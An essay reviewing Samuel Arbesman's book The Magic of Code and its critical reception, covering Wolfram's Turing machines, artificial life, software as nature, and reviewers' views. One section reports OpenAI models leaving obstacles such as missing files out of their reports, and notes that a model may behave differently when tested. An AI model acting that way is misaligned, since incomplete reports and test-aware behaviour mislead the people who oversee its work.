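Wolfram's simplest example is a tiny Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It appears to add 1 for inputs below 7, but given 7, it returns 9. It goes wrong again at 15, 23 and every later number whose binary form ends in three 1s, because the machine then changes extra digits on its way back along the tape. Another tiny machine adds 1 correctly up to 62 and then turns 63 into 72. Someone who tested either machine on a few small numbers would feel sure that it worked.

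Wolfram attributes this to what he calls computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. He argues that if people could foresee everything a program would do, they would have no reason to run it. This goes too far for ordinary software. A company runs its payroll program to get a lot of routine arithmetic done, even though it already knows how the program will behave. Wolfram also proves that some of his small machines add 1 correctly for every possible input, and programmers have proved important properties of much larger software, such as the compiler CompCert. His argument is stronger as a warning that proofs cover only the properties someone thought to state, and tests only the inputs someone tried.

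### Evolution and artificial life

In the third part, Arbesman treats living things as another source of unplanned complexity. According to the Free Beacon, he describes evolution as an algorithm, a fixed procedure for getting a result. The procedure makes copies with small errors, keeps the copies that reproduce best, and repeats, with no plan for an eye or a wing at any step.

Arbesman gives a chapter to artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the essential features of life in software. He told Rutt that its researchers reduce life or evolution to its simplest form, then add pieces back to see which ones matter. In an early example called Sugarscape, simple simulated creatures wander over a landscape, eat sugar and fight over it. The field was most popular in the 1990s, but Arbesman still follows it and says some of the most advanced work now takes place in Japan.

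Artificial life can produce programs that nobody wrote. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra and wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself there, with occasional errors. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions.

The book also introduces polycomputing, which the Free Beacon's reviewer describes as the idea that biology and computer science are both parts of a broader science of information. Josh Bongard and Michael Levin, who set out the idea in a 2023 paper, use the word more narrowly to mean that the same material can carry out several computations at once, with different observers using different results. This helps explain why living things are hard to alter safely. If one part of a cell does several jobs, improving one may damage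 another, much as changing a global variable can break other parts of a program.

The book ends with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the universe is a computer program. The Free Beacon says Arbesman finds it a step too far, but he told Rutt that he is basically agnostic and values the question mainly as a way to think about how computing relates to the physical world.

### Studying technology as a naturalist would

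Arbesman argued in an earlier book, *Overcomplicated* (2016), that technology too complex for people to fully understand behaves less like a mathematical model and more like the natural world. According to the publisher's description, people should stop expecting to find neat governing rules and should treat accidents and flukes as clues to how a system works. A naturalist studies an unfamiliar animal in the same way, by watching it and recording what it does before trying to explain it.

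On his website, Arbesman praises the "Linnaean instinct", the urge to collect and classify things, as a first step in exploring a new subject. He also compares the old parts of software with those of living things. In his newsletter issue *archaeology of biology and software*, he points out that human cells depend on DNA sequences that very different organisms also use. He calls these the "legacy code of biology", after the old code that programmers keep because newer code depends on it. He says both require people to work like archaeologists, and he recommends humility to anyone who wants to improve the human body.

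The publisher overstates how mysterious these failures are. The New York Stock Exchange traced its trading halt of 8 July 2015 within a day to a software update that had left some of its computers with incompatible settings, yet the publisher lists the halt among events that experts still cannot explain. Observation helps most when engineers use it to find a cause like this one, and the publisher's advice to "accept the chaos" would have served the exchange poorly.

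In *The Magic of Code*, Arbesman applies the same caution to simulations. He told Rutt that SimCity is good for learning how complex systems produce consequences nobody planned, but useless for studying parking, since he doesn't think the original version had any parking lots. Such a program can do what its author intended and still mislead someone who assumes it works like a real city. The Arts Desk quotes his warning, near the end of the book, that "we cannot fall prey to an unexamined view of our machines' outputs".

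The reviews in American Scientist, The Arts Desk and the Free Beacon don't mention any discussion in the book of AI safety or of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The subject does not come up in the interview with Rutt either. The physicist Brian Keating writes in the notes to another interview with Arbesman, *The World is Made of Code!*, that the real risk of code is "scale, not intelligence", but this is Keating's summary and may not be Arbesman's view.

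### Written and learned behaviour

Arbesman's advice becomes more important if people stop reading code. The computer scientist Nir Shavit predicts that they will in his essay *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026). He expects AI-written code to develop as chess programs did. Those programs at first imitated human players, then trained by playing against themselves and found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit thinks programs will become "algorithmic objects", which people test but do not read, and computer science will become more like a natural science. He is not very worried about this, because he thinks the AI that wrote a program will always be available to analyse or change it.

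The software developer and author Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, gives reasons to doubt that readable code will disappear. He describes an experiment by the programmer Sam Ruby with a web application written in Ruby, a fairly readable language. The application took up about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that an LLM processes. Translated into C, a lower-level language, it took up about 4 million. An LLM working only on the C version would have to process far more text, so readable languages may survive because they require less processing by LLMs as well as being easier for people.

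Even an unreadable program consists of exact instructions, which someone could trace with enough effort, as Lomont did with the magic constant. An LLM's behaviour is harder to trace because no one writes it line by line. Developers write the training code and choose the examples and rewards, but the training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Engineers can look at all of these numbers, but nobody knows how to work out most of the model's behaviour from them. Wolfram compares such systems to trained wild animals, which may behave well for a long time and then do something unexpected.

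OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives an example from testing. In two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

If a conventional program failed to report a missing file, a programmer could find where the code should check for the file and add a line that prints a warning. An LLM has no such line to correct. Fowler says more generally that engineers can usually fix a bug in conventional software, or at least switch off the part that contains it, but have no such simple remedy for an LLM. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. Written instructions can change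 learned behaviour a good deal, but they do not guarantee the change as a corrected line of code would.

The naturalist's method suits LLMs better than it suits ordinary software, because we can't understand an LLM by reading its code. OpenAI found the omissions by observing the models on set tasks and comparing them with an earlier one. But the method has limits that a naturalist studying beetles does not face. Companies replace their models every few months, and tests of GPT-6 Astra could not have shown that its successors would leave out more. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. As with Wolfram's adding machines, a long run of good results does not rule out a failure on the next input.

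A naturalist also can't control how beetles behave, whereas an AI company can retrain a model, restrict what it may do or decide not to release it. Users have fewer options, but they can apply Arbesman's warning about outputs. For example, when an agent reports that it has finished a job, they can check whether it found all the files it needed.

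## How was the book received?

Most reviewers enjoyed *The Magic of Code*, often because Arbesman clearly enjoys his subject. They disagreed about whether he takes the comparison with magic too far, how much a beginner can learn from the book, and how seriously it treats the dangers of code.

The most favourable review, by Raj Rao Nadakuditi in the March–April 2026 issue of *American Scientist*, contains no real criticism. Nadakuditi teaches engineering at the University of Michigan. In the Washington Free Beacon, Matthew Phillips liked the book but objected strongly to its biblical comparisons. The reviewer for The Arts Desk, a British arts website, found most of it engrossing and gave it three stars out of five.

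The publisher's page for Arbesman's book also quotes briefly from reviews in the Wall Street Journal and Kirkus, a trade magazine that reviews books for shops and libraries. The Journal's reviewer wrote that Arbesman's "hit rate is high enough" to carry readers along, which implies some misses. Kirkus called the book "challenging but rewarding". Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they show only that both reviewers found something to praise.

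The same page carries endorsements from the writers Cal Newport, Joshua Foer, Annie Duke, Kevin Kelly and Linda Liukas. Publishers usually collect endorsements before a book comes out, and they carry less weight than reviews. Kelly, who calls the book "a lot of fun", helped found Wired, where Arbesman was a contributing writer, and has long served on the board of the Long Now Foundation, where Arbesman is a research fellow. Kelly and Liukas both praise the book's breadth, which led some reviewers to call it shallow.

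Goodreads readers were about as positive as The Arts Desk. Their average rating is about 3.5 out of 5, and 21 of the 45 ratings are three stars. That is too few ratings to show what readers in general think, but some of the comments are more specific than the professional reviews.

### Complaints about the magic

Phillips thinks the book's biblical comparisons glorify something ordinary and grossly exaggerate what code can do. Arbesman likens code's creative potential to the creation of the world in Genesis. He also draws on the bioethicist Leon Kass's reading of the Tower of Babel to suggest that mathematics and computation have given people a common language again. Phillips forgives the exaggeration because he finds Arbesman earnest and curious.

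The Genesis comparison is partly apt. God says "Let there be light" and light appears, so the words act directly on the world. But God needs no materials in that story, while a program can change only what its computer stores or controls.

The Babel comparison is less flattering to code than Phillips suggests. In the story, people who share one language start building a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their speech. Kass reads this as a warning about human pride and sees modern science and technology as another attempt at the same project. If Arbesman follows Kass closely, the comparison expresses worry about computing as well as praise.

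Phillips also overstates what Arbesman says about enchantment. He says Arbesman insists that Western civilization is flooded with charm and fascination. But in the passage that brettworks reproduces, Arbesman claims only that enchantment "never disappeared" and exists alongside dull corporate programming.

The reviewer for The Arts Desk objects that the book's description of software as "spells of crystallized thought" would also fit a poem, a mathematical proof or a symphonic score. Arbesman's answer, given on The Jim Rutt Show, is that a computer can execute code, while words in a book do nothing by themselves. In a passage quoted by American Scientist, he likewise writes that people can use code "not just to persuade or entertain but to act in the world". The Arts Desk's reviewer accepts that code is also thought that turns into action.

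That deals with the poem, but a score is also a set of instructions. Musicians interpret a score, whereas a player piano reads holes in a roll of paper and strikes the matching keys, even if the holes are in the wrong places. Looms were already weaving patterns from punched cards in much the same way in the early nineteenth century. So machines can carry out other kinds of writing besides code.

A piano roll plays the same tune every time, but a program's next step can depend on earlier results. The same computer can also run payroll in the morning and a game in the afternoon. Arbesman's reply would be stronger if it mentioned this flexibility.

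Proofs are a harder case, because some are now code. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. But running such a proof only confirms that it is correct, while most programs are meant to do something else.

Phillips's complaint is about proportion, and the fact that computers execute code does not answer it. A program that switches off a kettle acts in the world, but that does not justify comparing it to Genesis.

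Several readers on Goodreads thought the book had too much magic in it. Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, who called his December 2025 review "The Story of an Extended Metaphor", enjoyed the book but felt that Arbesman wasted too much time reinforcing the comparison between code and magic. Mikhail Filatov complained in August 2025 that there was too much Kabbalah and Torah for a book about code. In September 2025, another reader wrote that the comparison could have worked once or twice, but not all the time.

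Arbesman told The Jim Rutt Show he hoped he had not offered so many analogies that the comparison "fully breaks". Rutt thought the four parallels with magic stayed "within the tolerable range for entertainment purposes". But in his Next Big Idea Club summary, Arbesman says thinking about magic is "more than a fun analogy" because it can teach people about computation. The complaints about repetition matter more if the parallels are meant to teach, since a reader who already understands that code is text that makes things happen will learn little from another example.

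### Lore and basics

The Arts Desk's reviewer calls the book "computer lore, rather than computer science", meaning that it gathers stories and facts from the large literature on software and adds Arbesman's own memories. The reviewer finds some of the memories unengaging. Arbesman calls the 1996 McDonald's website "adorable" for its hand-drawn graphics and childishly simple design, but the reviewer doubts that this will enchant anyone who never used the site. The reviewer also finds the coverage of some topics too brief and says that understanding cells and tissues in computational terms probably deserves a whole book.

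The reviewer, who does not program, wanted more explanation of the basics and recommended Daniel Hillis's *The Pattern on the Stone*. Hillis starts with switches. If two switches sit one after the other on a wire, a lamp lights only when both are on, so the circuit works like "and". If they sit on separate branches, the lamp lights when either is on, like "or". Engineers can combine such circuits into one that adds numbers, and eventually into one that follows a program. Readers who follow these steps can see how a machine made of switches runs code.

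According to a long summary that a reader named Jung posted on Goodreads in September 2025, *The Magic of Code* introduces George Boole's logic of true and false and describes how compilers translate code. But Arbesman gives more attention to what programming is like. People on Hacker News who had seen only the introduction asked what the rest contained, and Arbesman replied that he tries to convey how programming feels, including the "vibes" of different languages. Some of them told him that a chapter from the middle would have been a better sample. Another commenter mentioned Charles Petzold's *Code*, which builds a computer from simple parts, and Arbesman called it a great book. He seems to see his book as a companion to such explanations rather than a replacement for them.

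Nadakuditi considers accessibility one of the book's greatest strengths. Jeff, a professional developer who reviewed the Kindle edition on Goodreads in June 2025, agrees that almost anyone who can read could follow its explanation of the basics. But both already knew the subject, and experts often misjudge what beginners will find clear.

Beginners on Goodreads were divided. John, who had no background in the subject, wrote in October 2025 that the book was inspiring but very dense and hard to understand. David, who was new to programming, enjoyed it that December and planned to use it as a starting point for further reading. However, he already knew the biology and complexity science in the last part and likes books that ramble. Another reader, Kevin, complained in July 2025 that the book was neither deep enough to learn from nor systematic enough for an introduction. It is probably better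 suited to newcomers who want to know why people love programming than to those who want to know how a computer works.

Reviewers also disagreed about how well the book describes programming. Nadakuditi praises its picture of a programmer's daily life, with its cryptic error messages, trial and error, and absorption that makes hours slip away. He likes that Arbesman presents programmers as creators, like writers or painters, instead of eccentric geniuses or anonymous hackers. One Goodreads reader, who had lived and worked through many of the book's examples, had hoped to read about writing code and watching it come to life, but found mostly vague connections between computing, life and religion.

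Nadakuditi mainly describes the experience of one person working on a program, which is the kind of programming Arbesman has done. Large projects can feel quite different. Rutt told Arbesman on The Jim Rutt Show that he once had 200 technical staff on a single project, and that it was not much different from running a railway. He said the project's success depended much more on management than on "technical magic".

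The Arts Desk notes that *The Magic of Code* mentions *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects, which is famous for its argument that adding people to a late project makes it later.

### Optimism and risk

The Arts Desk calls Arbesman a "techno-optimist" in a photo caption and says under the headline that his "wide-eyed take" cannot quite dispel the dangers. Nadakuditi, by contrast, says Arbesman is careful not to romanticize code. In his reading, the book warns that code can reinforce inequities or do harm if only a technical elite controls it.

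The book supports part of each view. Arbesman does include warnings, and he calls AI systems "greedy demons", but the warnings seem to take up little space. The Arts Desk's reviewer points out that the one about trusting machines' outputs comes on the second-to-last page and could be the start of another book. Arbesman strikes a similar balance in his own summary, where he concedes in half a sentence that issues around social media and AI "are concerning" and then says that there is also much potential.

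Nadakuditi is right that Arbesman is open about what code can do wrong, but his writing is often romantic. In a passage that American Scientist quotes with approval, Arbesman describes code as "both soaring beauty and ugly details" and writes of its "crackling energy".

The reviewers also took different messages from the book about whether people or code are in control. The Arts Desk's reviewer finds the subtitle, *How Digital Language Created and Connects Our World—and Shapes Our Future*, slightly overwrought, and says it is easy to get the impression that code itself has agency, even though people make it. Nadakuditi comes away thinking that the power of code lies in human choices.

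The book's text is closer to Nadakuditi's view, since in the passage about crystallized thought, the ideas in the code come from the programmer. The impression that code shapes the future by itself comes more from the subtitle and the marketing. For example, the top of the publisher's page has an endorsement from Liukas that calls code "a universal force". Such language can mislead, because people who believe that code acts by itself have less reason to ask who wrote it and whom it benefits.

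The reviewers pay uneven attention to AI. Phillips is the most enthusiastic and says that tools such as ChatGPT make Arbesman's hope of giving everyone the power to create software more plausible than ever. Nadakuditi does not mention AI, although his review came out in 2026. His examples of tools that have opened programming to more people are spreadsheets, visual programming environments and accessible languages.

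The Arts Desk mentions AI mainly when complaining that the book's passages on training data are dated. On 23 June 2025, thirteen days after the book came out, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The reviewer adds that Arbesman cares more about general principles than about solving particular problems, and that part of the book should last longer.

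No AI safety writer appears to have published a response to the book. The bluntest comment on its optimism came from a Goodreads user named Gavin, who wrote "Pollyanna in the fab" on the day of publication, while still reading the book. Pollyanna is the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a 1913 children's novel, and a fab is a factory that makes computer chips.

The reviewer for The Arts Desk ends by hoping that Arbesman will write a second, more cautionary book. His earlier book *Overcomplicated* was close to that, but it came out years before ChatGPT and so could not address the AI systems that now worry many readers.
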